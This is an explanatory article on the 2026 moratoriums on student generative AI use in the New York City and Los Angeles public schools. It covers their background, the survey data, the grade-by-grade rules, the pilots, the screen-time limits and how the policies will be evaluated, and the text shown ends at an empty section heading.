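# Limits on student AI use in New York City and Los Angeles schools, 2026

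## What did US schools do about AI before 2026?

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative artificial intelligence (AI), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. New York City Public Schools (NYCPS) announced a moratorium for the 2026–27 school year. It applies to children from 2-K, the city's free programme for two-year-olds, up to eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) puts the number affected at nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of enrolment. The same day, officials of the Los Angeles Unified School District (LAUSD) disclosed that they had blocked generative AI on district-issued devices for every student, an estimated 378,000 according to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

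The New York City and Los Angeles school districts both blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. Both had moved towards letting students use it before the end of 2023.

### Generative AI and older school software

New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, which explains the district's policy to families, uses AI as a broad term for computer systems that find patterns, make predictions or create content. Generative AI is the type that produces new content, such as text, pictures or sound recordings, when a user asks for it. The city's moratorium applies only to generative AI.

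A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. When a student types a request, the model predicts the first fragment of a plausible reply, adds it to the text, and then predicts the next, continuing until the reply is complete. The resulting essay is new, so a teacher who searches for copied sentences may find none. The same process accounts for many of the errors, because a false sentence can be as plausible a continuation as a true one. Another problem, described by Blume (2026) in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, is that the software can do work that teachers want students to do themselves. Some tools insert a few mistakes or current slang so that a paper looks like a student's own.

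Schools had an older kind of AI, predictive AI, well before ChatGPT. One example from the California Department of Education is adaptive learning platforms, which adjust the difficulty, pace and type of material to each learner's performance. The simplest of these programs use a child's past answers to estimate which exercise would suit the child next, then pick it from a stock that people have written. They cannot write new text, such as a book report. Many products now combine both kinds of AI, so the boundary between them is harder to enforce than the definitions suggest. In 2023, Keith Krueger, who heads an association of school technology officials, warned that AI was "probably in almost every product that you already purchase" (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*).

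Student-facing AI is generative AI that students use themselves, such as a chatbot that answers a 12-year-old's questions about fractions. Teacher-facing AI is generative AI that teachers use, for example to draft a lesson plan that they correct before using it in class. The September 2026 limits apply to student-facing use, and teachers in both cities may still use AI in their own work. Students who are kept from using chatbots may therefore still fill in worksheets that a chatbot drafted.

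### Who decides in each city

A US school district is the local public body that runs an area's public schools, and it has wide freedom to decide what goes on its computers. In New York City, the mayor appoints the schools chancellor, who runs the system, while a separate body, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on contracts, including those with software companies. The mayor is therefore ultimately responsible for AI policy, which can change when a new mayor takes office. The ChatGPT block and its reversal both happened under Mayor Eric Adams and his chancellor, David Banks. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and his chancellor, Kamar Samuels, introduced the moratorium.

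Los Angeles's public schools are run separately from the city government. Voters elect a seven-member school board, one member for each part of the district, and the board appoints a superintendent to run the schools. The board sets general policy by resolution, while the superintendent's staff write much of the detail. For example, Los Angeles Unified School District's *Responsible Use Policy (RUP) for District Computer and Network Systems* (2023) brought AI into the district's computer rules. The chief information officer issued this bulletin as a policy of the superintendent, under a rule on internet use that the board had adopted in 2002. Staff could regulate a new technology this way without a new board vote, and in 2026 senior administrators again acted on their own authority when they blocked generative AI.

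### The ChatGPT blocks of 2022–23

ChatGPT could write a competent essay on most school subjects in seconds. Districts could block it quickly because they already filtered websites on school computers. Los Angeles added ChatGPT to its filter in December 2022. In a statement quoted in Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, the district called this a pre-emptive step to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted".

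New York's block on ChatGPT became public on 3 January 2023. The city gave broader reasons than Los Angeles had, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. A spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, said in Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* that the tool could supply quick answers but did not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. The district makes a similar argument in 2026, warning on its page for families that generative AI can let students bypass thinking they need to do themselves.

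The block covered only the education department's own devices and networks, so students could still open ChatGPT on a phone or home computer. Schools that wanted to study the technology could ask for access. Chancellor Banks later pointed out that the department had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

The dates only partly support the claim in Klein's 2023 article that New York spurred other districts to restrict the chatbot. Los Angeles had already acted, and Nolan, in *Here are the schools and colleges*, reports that Seattle also restricted it in December. Baltimore County, in Maryland, told Chalkbeat in early January that it had blocked the site "earlier in the school year". New York's own block may also date from December, since Lyle told Government Technology that the department had imposed it that month at schools' request. Oakland, California, is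 more likely to have followed New York, since Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, lists it among the districts that acted after the two largest. It seems that several districts restricted the chatbot at about the same time, and that New York's decision got the most attention because of its size.

Many districts left ChatGPT open, including Chicago, Philadelphia and Prince George's County, Maryland, though Prince George's County put it under review. A spokesperson for Cobb County, Georgia, said a good teacher could use it to help students develop critical thinking, the skill New York feared it would harm. Some New York teachers disagreed with their department. Adam Stevens, who taught history at Brooklyn Tech, a high school, compared the alarm to earlier worries about Google and suggested that a class could work out together how to improve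 on the chatbot's answer to an essay question.

New York's position softened quickly. City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported that by February officials were looking for suitable "guardrails." In May, Chancellor Banks publicly reversed course. He wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the early caution had been justified, but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would go on to work in a world where they needed to understand it. He cited a Queens middle school where students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were accurate, an exercise that the 2026 moratorium no longer allows in class for students of that age.

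Banks cited no measured effect on learning. He based his essay on talks with technology companies and on what the city's teachers were already trying. The city had no better evidence when it blocked ChatGPT, since the tool was about a month old.

### What the districts allowed by 2025

In August 2023 the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said that the district was looking into a more permissive AI policy, and the district issued a revised Responsible Use Policy on 9 October. Every student who uses the district's network has to sign it, along with a parent and a teacher. Students under 13 agree not to use AI tools. Older students agree to keep personal information, their own or anyone else's, out of their prompts and to cite AI when they use it as a source. They also agree to use only software that the district has authorised and not to get around its filters. Students who break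 the rules can lose access to the network and, in serious cases, be suspended or expelled.

The age limit matches the one in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that protects personal information online services collect from children under 13. The bulletin cites that law as one of its legal authorities. The district therefore probably chose the limit with data privacy in mind, and the limit is little evidence of the age at which a chatbot starts to help or harm learning.

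By the 2025–26 school year, Los Angeles students could use approved generative AI tools if they were 13 or older, had completed instruction in digital citizenship (how to behave safely and honestly online), and had reviewed the Responsible Use Policy, a district spokesperson told the trade publication K-12 Dive. Just before the September 2026 announcement, Dale's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* still described this as current policy and added that students were to use the tools at their teacher's direction. The district had also launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed, in March 2024.

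New York began with advice and research. Banks promised teachers a toolkit for lessons about AI and a collection of examples from the city's schools. In October 2023 the district announced an AI Policy Lab, to be run with the nonprofit InnovateEDU. The lab would be the hub of a network of roughly 15 districts and would study privacy, cybersecurity, teachers' use of AI in planning, how to inform parents, and the ethics of letting students use tools like ChatGPT for assignments. Neither Banks's essay nor the plans for the lab included a minimum age like the one in Los Angeles. On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released draft guidance for educators and school leaders that would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers.

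In September 2026, Los Angeles suspended rules that had allowed teenagers to use AI under set conditions and had already excluded younger children. New York set firm limits by grade that month, after earlier statements that had mostly encouraged schools to explore AI.

### How many students use AI, and how many have had lessons about it

While districts worked on their rules, AI use became common among students. The most recent national figures come from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the report in April and May 2026, and 70 per cent said they used AI tools for schoolwork. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports a similar result from a late 2025 survey of 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 by Britebound, a careers nonprofit. In that survey, 44 per cent used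 AI for both school and personal purposes and 23 per cent for school only, a total of 67 per cent.

Other surveys give lower figures. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 54 per cent had ever used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Only 10 per cent did all or most of their schoolwork that way. The gap between 54 and 70 per cent may reflect different definitions of AI use rather than a jump in use within eight months. Pew asked about chatbots, whereas Common Sense Media counted any website or app that simulates human intelligence to solve problems or generate content, and 41 per cent of its AI users named a reading or writing assistant such as Grammarly.

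RAND, a research organisation, has better evidence of growth because it measured AI use for homework twice in 2025. Between May and December, the share of students using it rose from 49 to 63 per cent in high school and from 30 to 46 per cent in middle school, K-12 Dive reported. The middle school figure is the most relevant to New York's moratorium, which covers every middle school grade. The surveys of teenagers include only the oldest children under the moratorium, and none of these studies measures use in elementary school.

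Students use AI in very different ways. In the Common Sense Media survey, 63 per cent of AI users said they got answers from it in some form, and 25 per cent said they used an answer unchanged. But 77 per cent also used it for tasks other than getting answers, such as brainstorming or checking finished work. Many students did both, so an overall figure for AI use does not distinguish copying from revising.

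Far fewer students have had any teaching on the subject. In the same survey, 44 per cent said a teacher had ever discussed when to use AI for schoolwork and when not to. Thirty per cent said a teacher had discussed how to use it safely, 27 per cent what it is and how it works, and 26 per cent how to tell whether its information is accurate. RAND had found much the same a year earlier. More than 80 per cent of students reported that their teachers had not explicitly taught them to use AI for schoolwork, and only 35 per cent of district leaders said their schools gave students any training, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026).

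Educators reported more AI instruction than teenagers did. Nearly eight in ten told the EdWeek Research Center in December 2025 and January 2026 that high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, a result that Langreo and Baker contrast with the teenagers' answers. The question may explain part of the difference, because an educator can truthfully say yes if one course in the district covers AI, while students can report only on their own classes. The surveys of teenagers also include some who have not yet reached high school. The students' own answers are the better guide to how many have had such a lesson, and well under half said they had.

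## What did New York City decide?

On 2 September 2026, Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels announced a policy with one set of rules for generative AI and another for screens. Both took effect when classes began on 10 September. The AI rules are a moratorium, or temporary ban, lasting one school year, although parents and advocates had asked for two. In a transcript of the announcement, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mamdani explains that the city wanted to review the results after a fixed period and may then extend or amend the policy.

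Both men based their arguments on children's age. Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen, where a six-year-old is too young to use a stove or slice an onion but a 16-year-old can learn. Samuels argued that a first-grader sounding out a word, or an eighth-grader solving for *x*, learns by getting it wrong and trying again, and he did not want software to do that work for them. The rules therefore loosen as students get older, with the sharpest change between eighth and ninth grade.

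### From 2-K to eighth grade

New York City Public Schools forbids software with student-facing generative AI from 2-K through eighth grade, so the ban covers middle school as well as primary school.

Schools may keep a program if the company switches off its generative features. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, said that a program would be removed from schools if its AI could not be turned off, and 38 products were due either to have their AI turned off or to be removed. Schools may also keep software that uses only predictive AI, although the time a child spends on it normally counts towards the screen limits.

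The same rules apply to outside organisations that teach in school buildings during school hours and to early childhood programmes that the city pays other providers to run. The district has promised separate guidance for after-school programmes, in line with the policy.

The moratorium does not stop a teacher from explaining to a seventh-grade class how a chatbot works, since a lesson about AI need not involve using it. But Hidalgo (2026) points out in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, written for the civic technology group BetaNYC, that the city has not planned any such lessons for the younger grades. One council member, Gale Brewer, seems to have thought it had. In a statement issued with the mayor's announcement, she welcomed "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8", which is not in the district's own account of the policy.

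The mayor also barred companion chatbots, which offer emotional support or company, in every grade, including high school. Hidalgo calls this the widest and least discussed part of the policy. The NYC Mayor's Office described the ban in one sentence and didn't define companion chatbots. A definition would matter most in high schools, where students may use some AI tools and an ordinary chatbot can become a companion if a student starts to confide in it.

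### Individual screens

The screen rules limit 1:1 screen time, when a student works directly on a computer or tablet in class. The rules allow none for students in second grade and below. The district recommends no more than 30 minutes a day for grades 3 to 5 and no more than 45 for grades 6 to 8, but a school that exceeds these recommended limits breaks no rule. High schools have no screen limit, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

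Teachers may still use a computer, tablet or interactive board to teach a whole class or a small group. New York City Public Schools says it aims to cut routine device use that gets in the way of discussion, reading and writing, hands-on work and sustained attention. So second graders may watch a video together as a class, but not individually on separate tablets.

The limits exclude several kinds of screen use, including tests, remote instruction days, assistive technology (tools that a student with a disability needs to learn or communicate), and teaching that the district has approved centrally, such as e-books, coding, robotics and simulations. A child could therefore spend well over the recommended time on a screen while the school stays within the limits. Tests also help explain why the limits change at third grade. Chalkbeat reports that state testing begins that year, increasingly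 on computers, and that this is one reason some districts allow devices from then on.

### High school

Students may not use AI in most high school classrooms either (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). The exceptions are career courses and five pilot programmes. Every high school student must also take some lessons about AI.

These lessons consist of two 45-minute modules a year on how AI works, data privacy and bias, and suitable uses of AI in school. Under the policy, students who join neither a pilot nor a career course get only these 90 minutes of AI a year.

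Career and technical education prepares students for particular jobs or industry certificates, and some of this coursework requires AI tools. Students may use the tools for that coursework under a teacher's supervision. They also take a longer AI literacy course, as do students in the pilots, and schools have to notify their families.

The pilots use five products that the district has already approved. The times below combine details from New York City Public Schools and the NYC Mayor's Office.

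| Pilot | What students do with it | Time for each student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely, analyse texts and support claims with evidence in English classes | One activity of 10 to 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, in class only and never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise on texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
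| Playlab | Use applications made for one assignment and examine the AI's output for bias and reasoning | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Find a problem in their community and develop an AI solution | One class period a week for a semester |

It is unclear whether these times are binding. Mamdani spoke of a maximum of 45 minutes a week, and his office says students will use Quill for "no more than" 15 minutes and Edia for no more than 20. The district, however, lists its times as examples of expected usage. For Brisk Teaching, it gives a weekly total of 20 to 40 minutes but also one or two sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, which add up to 30 at most.

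Mamdani also said that "none of these programs are chatbots". A week later Gould reported that some of them include chatbots to help with reading, maths and grammar. Mamdani may have meant general-purpose chatbots, because he then named ChatGPT and Claude as products that the pilots would not bring in. A narrower tool can still talk with a student about one equation or paragraph, and much of the coaching in the pilots presumably works that way.

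No more than 50,000 students in general education classes may take part. Each high school may include at most five classes, and each student may join only one pilot. The mayor's office describes 50,000 as about 5 per cent of the city's public school students. Chalkbeat puts it at roughly 17 per cent of high school students, which is the more useful figure because younger children cannot take part. Participation may well stay far below the limit, since with 30 students to a class, more than 330 high schools would have to fill all five classes to reach it.

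Part of the district's case for the tools is that a teacher can work with one small group while the other students practise on their own and get feedback that a worksheet cannot give. The district's listed criteria for choosing the five tools include approval in its privacy review, support for writing or maths in which students do their own thinking, help for teachers who want to build their own AI tools, and project-based learning. The district does not list evidence that a tool has improved students' results.

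### Exceptions for disabled students and English learners

The AI moratorium and the screen limits do not apply to assistive technology in a student's Individualized Education Program (IEP) or 504 plan, the legally binding documents that set out the support a US student with a disability receives. The district has to provide this technology whatever its own policy is. Brady gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy who type with their eyes while a camera follows their gaze. Some write whole papers this way, and a limit of 30 or 45 minutes would shut them out of lessons.

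Students with disabilities and students learning English can also keep using "other necessary tools" that no plan requires. For English learners, Brady cited Hello, an app the education department created to translate between teachers and students or parents. Samuels added that students could use technology that helps them communicate with their own parents. Teachers who think another assistive tool would help a disabled student can raise it with their school's IEP coordinator.

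Schools have considerable room to decide what counts as "necessary". Generative AI can translate a science text for a student newly arrived from Ecuador, but the same program can also simplify the text, summarise it or answer the questions at the end. The district has not spelled out which uses give a student access to the lesson and which do the student's work. For disabled students, the team that writes the IEP or 504 plan decides case by case, but English learners without disabilities have no such team.

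### What teachers may do with AI

Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but remain responsible for the accuracy of the result. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide a student's placement, promotion or graduation. Qualified staff must write all special education documents themselves, and only they may provide counselling or help in a crisis.

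Samuels said this guidance had not changed since the March draft. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, compares that draft to a traffic light. Lesson planning was green, grading was red, and students' own use was yellow, for caution. The September policy replaced the caution on student use with a ban through eighth grade and a short list of permitted uses in later grades. News 12 reported that the March guidance also required a person to review AI-drafted materials before they went out and ruled out AI translations as the final version of critical messages.

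Staff may not accept free software from companies if it would normally cost money, so teachers cannot avoid the purchasing rules by signing a class up for a free subscription.

### The privacy review and its gaps

Before a school may use a tool with students, the tool must pass a review called the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), which News 12 describes as a ten-step process. The district uses ERMA to carry out New York State Education Law 2-d, which protects student data. The law and its regulations require every company that works with the district to sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, explain what information it collects and how it protects it, and meet recognised security standards.

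The ERMA review covers only privacy and security. New York City Public Schools acknowledges that the review leaves out algorithmic bias, effects on equity and whether a tool helps students learn, and says it is committed to building the capacity to examine them. A maths program that stores its data safely could therefore pass even if it doesn't help students learn.

On 2 September, the mayor's office announced an "exhaustive review" of all technology in the schools, including prior research and evidence of a tool's effect on teaching. After the review, the city would bar anything not "mission-critical to learning". The office set no date for completing the review. Principals, who had been unable to buy education software for nearly two months, could immediately do so again, but Chalkbeat reports that requests under $25,000 now need an additional check by the education department's technology,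 legal and contracts teams. Deputy Chancellor Lindsey Oates warned principals that these checks would take time.

### One school week under the policy

A second-grader has no laptop or tablet of her own in class. Her teacher can show a story on the interactive board and discuss it with the class, and the children then write about it by hand. She may still take a short reading test on a tablet, because tests are exempt.

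Under the recommendation, a fourth grader can spend up to 30 minutes a day on a device, or two and a half hours a week. For example, a student might spend 20 minutes doing maths exercises on a laptop and ten minutes typing a paragraph. Time spent reading a centrally approved e-book does not count toward the limit. A maths program can choose easier or harder exercises based on the student's answers, but it cannot have a chatbot that explains the exercises.

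The recommended limit for a seventh-grader is three hours and 45 minutes a week across all subjects. If her English class types essays for 30 minutes on Tuesday, her other teachers have 15 minutes left that day. Middle school students usually have a different teacher for each subject, so someone has to keep track of the total, but the district has not said who. She may not use generative AI in any of these classes. The policy does not stop her from using ChatGPT on her own phone at home.

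Tenth-graders in the Edia pilot may use the program in maths class for up to 20 minutes a week, with the teacher present, or at most ten hours over 30 weeks. The program takes them through problems in steps and prompts them to explain their reasoning. They cannot use it for homework. Each student may join only one pilot, so they cannot also join the Quill pilot in English. Tenth-graders have no daily screen limit, so those outside the pilots may type notes on a laptop all day, but they may use generative AI only if a career course calls for it.

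### How the city will judge the year

A new body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, will assess the moratorium and the pilots. The city says the coalition will consist of students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. Its recommendations are due in April 2027, about seven months into the school year. The district is also developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one".

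To find out whether the moratorium helped children learn, the city would have to estimate how the same children would have done without it. One way is to compare schools that lost AI with similar schools that never had it. Suppose children at one elementary school spent an hour a week with an AI reading tutor last year, while children at a similar school nearby had no AI. The moratorium takes the tutor away from the first school and changes nothing at the second. If reading scores then rise by three points at the first school and four at the second, most of the rise probably comes from things that affected both schools, and the one-point gap is a rough estimate of the tutor's effect on scores.

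This only works if the city knows which schools used AI, and how much. Officials have admitted that they have little hard data on AI use across the city's 1,600 schools, Chalkbeat reported, and they declined to release the results of a survey that asked schools about it. Leonie Haimson, who sat on the education department's AI working groups, had already complained in a letter last December that officials refused to give her group even the names of the AI products in schools, according to Gothamist. When a reporter asked on 2 September whether the city now had a list of the products in use, Mamdani replied that it had catalogued those it would discontinue and the five it would allow. Such a catalogue does not show how many children used each product or for how long. Samuels has since acknowledged that schools may also have AI tools that are not on it. The unreleased survey could fill part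 of the gap if schools answered it carefully and reported how much they used AI.

The other way is to compare children under the moratorium with children who are not. New York has no such group in the same grades, because the ban covers every student in the district's schools from 2-K through eighth grade. Ninth-graders are a poor substitute because they are older, take different courses, and mostly cannot use AI in class either. Another city's schools would differ in curriculum and students. The new screen limits began on the same day as the moratorium, so even a clear change in reading scores could come from either.

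Students' use of AI at home also makes the moratorium's effects harder to judge. If New York's middle school students use AI for homework about as often as those in RAND's national survey, the moratorium separates students who use AI both at home and at school from those who use it only at home, a much smaller difference than the word "ban" implies. A coalition of the policy's critics, quoted in K-12 Dive, says one year is too short for a thorough review. A second year under the same rules would give the city more results but still no comparison group.

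The pilots offer a better chance, because most high school classes will not be in them. But schools have to apply, and those that do are likely to have keener teachers or better equipment, so their students might have improved more than others anyway. The usual remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use a tool or not, so that differences in results can be credited to the tool. The limit of five classes per school would suit such a trial well. If eight maths classes at a school wanted Edia, a lottery could pick five, and the other three would show how similar students did without it. The district has not announced a lottery and says it will review applications case by case.

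Even a good trial might show little, because students will use the tools only briefly. If a maths class meets five times a week for 45 minutes, Edia takes up about 9 per cent of class time, and an effect of ordinary size would be hard to detect in test scores after a few months. The five tools also do such different things that an average result across them would be of little use. Results for tenth-graders would not show what is right for seven-year-olds.

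The city can more easily learn whether teachers keep to the time limits, which products contain AI, and what students and families think of the pilots. That could help it decide whether to keep using a particular tool. Mamdani has set a higher standard, saying that evidence would guide the city's decisions and complaining that the only studies he had seen showing benefits for elementary and middle school students were sponsored by companies that stood to profit. The current plans are unlikely to produce any evidence on whether AI helps students in those grades learn.

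### What has happened since September

When classes began, the city was still working out which high schools would host the pilots and how students would join them, Gould reported. In October AIM for NYC, a group that wants a fuller moratorium, started a petition, *Cancel the High School Pilots*, against making students test AI for technology companies. Later that month Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) revealed the names of the flagged products, which the education department had withheld for more than a month.

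By late November the district had not named any pilot schools on its policy page. It was still inviting any high school to apply, and its evaluation plan was unfinished. If a pilot begins only in the second half of the school year, the coalition will have at most a few months of the pilot to consider before April.

The district had not published a list of the coalition's members either, and it told families on its page to check back for a coalition website. Two people have said they will serve on the city's advisory panel or task force, which is presumably the coalition. One is State Assembly Member Robert Carroll, who chairs the Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology and has introduced a bill similar to the city's policy. The other is Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, a group that represents the city's technology industry. In her statement announcing the role, which the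 NYC Mayor's Office published, she recommended giving high school students more than an hour a week with AI career tools in the future.

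## What did Los Angeles decide?

The elected Los Angeles school board voted in April and June 2026 to cut the time students spend on district laptops and tablets. Then, without a board vote, senior administrators blocked generative AI for every student. Board members learned of the block at a public meeting on 2 September.

### The April resolution

The first resolution came from Nick Melvoin, the board member for the city's Westside. The district had sent every child home with a device for remote lessons during the Covid-19 pandemic. Melvoin said in April that the district had never "recalibrated or reset our relationship with technology" afterwards, and that he still saw preschoolers on devices all day, according to LAist's *LAUSD's youngest students will start a screen-free school year*.

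The board passed the resolution unanimously on 21 April, the Miami Herald reported. LAUSD's *L.A. Unified Board Approves Board Member Nick Melvoin’s Resolution* lists four of the other six members as co-sponsors, so Melvoin had a majority before the meeting began.

The resolution required staff to write a screen-time policy by June, in time for the 2026–27 school year. According to K-12 Dive (2026), it let staff choose the number of minutes but specified other parts of the policy. Children through first grade would have no district devices, and every later grade would have daily and weekly screen-time limits. Staff were to encourage shared laptop carts or computer labs instead of individual devices in grades 2 to 5, and more work on paper. Students could no longer use YouTube or other video streaming on their own initiative, but teachers could still show videos to the class.

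The board also asked for a public report on all existing classroom technology contracts and an itemised list of the devices and software that the district and its schools had bought.

### The limits adopted in June

Staff presented a draft on 19 May. According to EdCal's *LAUSD considers limiting student screen use by grade spans*, the draft allowed up to 20 minutes a day in grades 2 and 3 and up to 30 in grades 4 and 5. For older students, it only recommended ranges of 60 to 120 minutes in middle school and 90 to 180 in high school.

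On 23 June the board adopted firm limits for every grade by six votes to none. Its president, Scott Schmerelson, recused himself because he owns stock in Google. Dale and Yu (2026) give the limits as the board passed them, with an amendment by Melvoin:

| Grades | Maximum time on a district device | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool to 1st | None | August 2026 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 20 minutes a day or 100 a week | November 2026 |
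| 4th and 5th | 30 minutes a day or 150 a week | November 2026 |
| 6th to 8th | 60 minutes a week per subject, 360 a week in all | January 2027 |
| 9th to 12th | 90 minutes a week per subject, 600 a week in all | January 2027 |

These limits cover homework in high school as well as the lower grades, according to *LA school district approves new screen time limits for students* (Leib, 2026).

The day after the vote, K-12 Dive reported different limits: 60 minutes a day for grades 2 to 5, and 120 minutes a day or 600 a week for all older students. These are probably from the proposal before Melvoin's amendment, which lowered the limits for several grades. If so, the amendment cut the weekly maximum for middle school from 600 minutes to 360 and kept it at 600 for high school.

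The amendment also divided the time by subject from sixth grade on. Melvoin explained that secondary teachers would struggle to coordinate one limit across five or six subjects. New York's recommended daily limit for middle school has this problem. In Los Angeles, a history teacher can plan an hour of laptop work a week without asking what the math teacher has assigned.

For a middle school student with six subjects, the allowances for each subject add up to exactly 360 minutes, or 72 minutes per school day. A high school student with six subjects would reach 540 minutes, so the 600-minute total limits only those who take seven or more.

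It is less clear whether younger children can combine their daily minutes into longer sessions. Dale and Yu describe the limit for third-graders as 20 minutes a day *or* 100 a week, which might permit two 50-minute sessions with a laptop cart. Leib describes 20 minutes a day with a weekly maximum of 100, which would rule that out. The difference matters to a teacher who wants a class to write and revise a story on laptops, because 20 minutes may barely be enough to hand out the devices, log in and type a paragraph.

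### Exceptions and devices at home

The limits don't apply to tests that the district or state requires, or to students in the district's Virtual Academy, who learn online. Students with disabilities may use a device for as long as they need to. The board also made exceptions for subjects that depend on computers, such as computer science, graphic design and yearbook. Virtual textbooks are exempt too, according to LAist's *The school year begins in LA with one big change*, so a student can spend much longer on a screen than the limits in the table.

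Other rules apply regardless of how much time a student has spent on a device. Elementary and middle school students may not use devices at lunch or recess except for school-approved work. The district must block games it has not approved, as well as YouTube, social media and streaming services unless a teacher approves their use.

Students no longer automatically receive a device to take home. According to LAist's *New LAUSD screen time rules*, parents must opt in, either when they enrol a child or later through the district's Parent Portal. Families of first-graders may also borrow a device, even though those children are not allowed to use one in class.

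This arrangement was partly a response to worries about poorer families. Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother whose family shares one computer, told the board in June that she did not want the children to lose tools that could help them read and learn. District staff had given a similar warning about efforts to provide devices to students who lack them. But the district's research office noted that a device does little for academic results without adult supervision, which some families have less time to provide. Letting parents request a device addresses Garcia's concern only if the families who most need one hear about the option and apply.

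### Cost and the first months

Staff estimated that the policy would cost up to $4 million upfront for laptop carts in elementary classrooms, and $1 million a year for software to track screen time and block content. For the $4 million estimate, they assumed that every eligible class would ask for a cart. In July, a district spokesperson told LAist that the district had spent none of this money and would discuss each school's needs early in the school year.

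The ban for the youngest children began with classes on 12 August. Superintendent Andrés Chait had warned in July that families might not see every change on the first day. Stephanie Levinson, who teaches at San Fernando Elementary, said shortly before term began that she had received no further guidance since the vote. She was about to teach a combined class of first- and second-graders, and the policy allows second-graders 20 minutes a day and first-graders none. In earlier years, some of her students had used a learning program while she taught others in a small group. Now she needed another activity for the students outside the group.

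Middle school teachers have until January to adjust. Armaghan Khan, a science teacher at Johnnie L. Cochran Middle School, estimated that his students did about 75 per cent of their classwork on a screen. If they have 250 minutes of science a week, that is nearly 190 minutes, about three times the new limit. Some of that work is simulated experiments, such as car crashes that demonstrate Newton's laws. Khan said his school had space for a laboratory but no budget for one, so he cannot easily replace the simulations with equipment.

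The tracking software records students' time but will not turn a device off when a student reaches the limit. The district plans to study the data at the end of the year and adjust the rules. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, has asked teachers to treat 2026–27 as a transition year. No technical barrier will stop a teacher from letting a class go over the limit, so in that respect the Los Angeles maximums are closer to New York's recommendations than they appear.

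Los Angeles should at least learn how much its students use district devices, while New York has struggled to measure its students' use of AI. Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, told Dale that the software can record the use of each app to the second, and that families, teachers and the board will eventually see the results. The software runs only on school-issued devices, so it will not record homework done on a family computer.

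Board Vice President Rocío Rivas, who co-sponsored the April resolution and voted for the policy, said that counting minutes might discourage multimedia projects and lead schools to audit minutes "instead of evaluating learning outcomes". Her concern is reasonable, because a minute spent editing a film about the water cycle uses up as much of the allowance as a minute spent clicking through a quiz. The board must review the policy in public at least once a year, which gives members a chance to change that rule.

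### How the AI moratorium came to light

The June policy set no specific limits on AI. Instead, the board created a temporary committee on generative AI to recommend rules. The committee includes three of the board's seven members: Kelly Gonez (chair), Melvoin and Tanya Ortiz Franklin.

The committee first met at 10 a.m. on 2 September. That morning, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (2026) reported that students aged 13 and over could still use approved tools under the previous year's rule. The district's presentation for the meeting listed unanswered questions, including at what age to introduce AI, how to tell whether it improves teaching and learning, and what families should know about their children's use of it.

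During the meeting, Sadaqatmal and Le told the members that students could no longer use generative AI on district devices. Gonez, a board member, replied that even she had thought last year's policy still applied. Blume reports that she later said with a smile, "Breaking news here in the committee." Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to ask for a moratorium, learned that the district already had one.

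Neither Gonez nor Melvoin opposed the block. Gonez told Dale that she largely agreed with it and that it gave the board time to think through a longer-term policy, though she did not expect it to be permanent. Melvoin wanted the district to publicise the change but was less comfortable with how it had come about, saying that it "didn't really come from the board".

Blume reports that the administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote on screen time. The ban is only loosely related to that vote, which limited how long students use devices, because it prohibits one kind of software for any length of time. Starting in January 2027, the board's policy will limit a tenth-grader to 90 minutes a week on a laptop in English, and under the administrators' ban the student may not use any of that time to ask a chatbot about a paragraph.

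The district's other explanations better account for the decision. Sadaqatmal called AI an emerging technology and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its choices. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed safeguards and how classes use AI. Those are reasons for a pause, but they do not explain why the board heard about it only after staff had put it in place.

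Officials said at the meeting that the block on AI would last until further notice, but the spokesperson said it covered the 2026–27 school year. If the board has not agreed on new rules by the summer of 2027, AI would stay blocked under the first description, but schools would be unsure which rules apply under the second.

### What the moratorium covers

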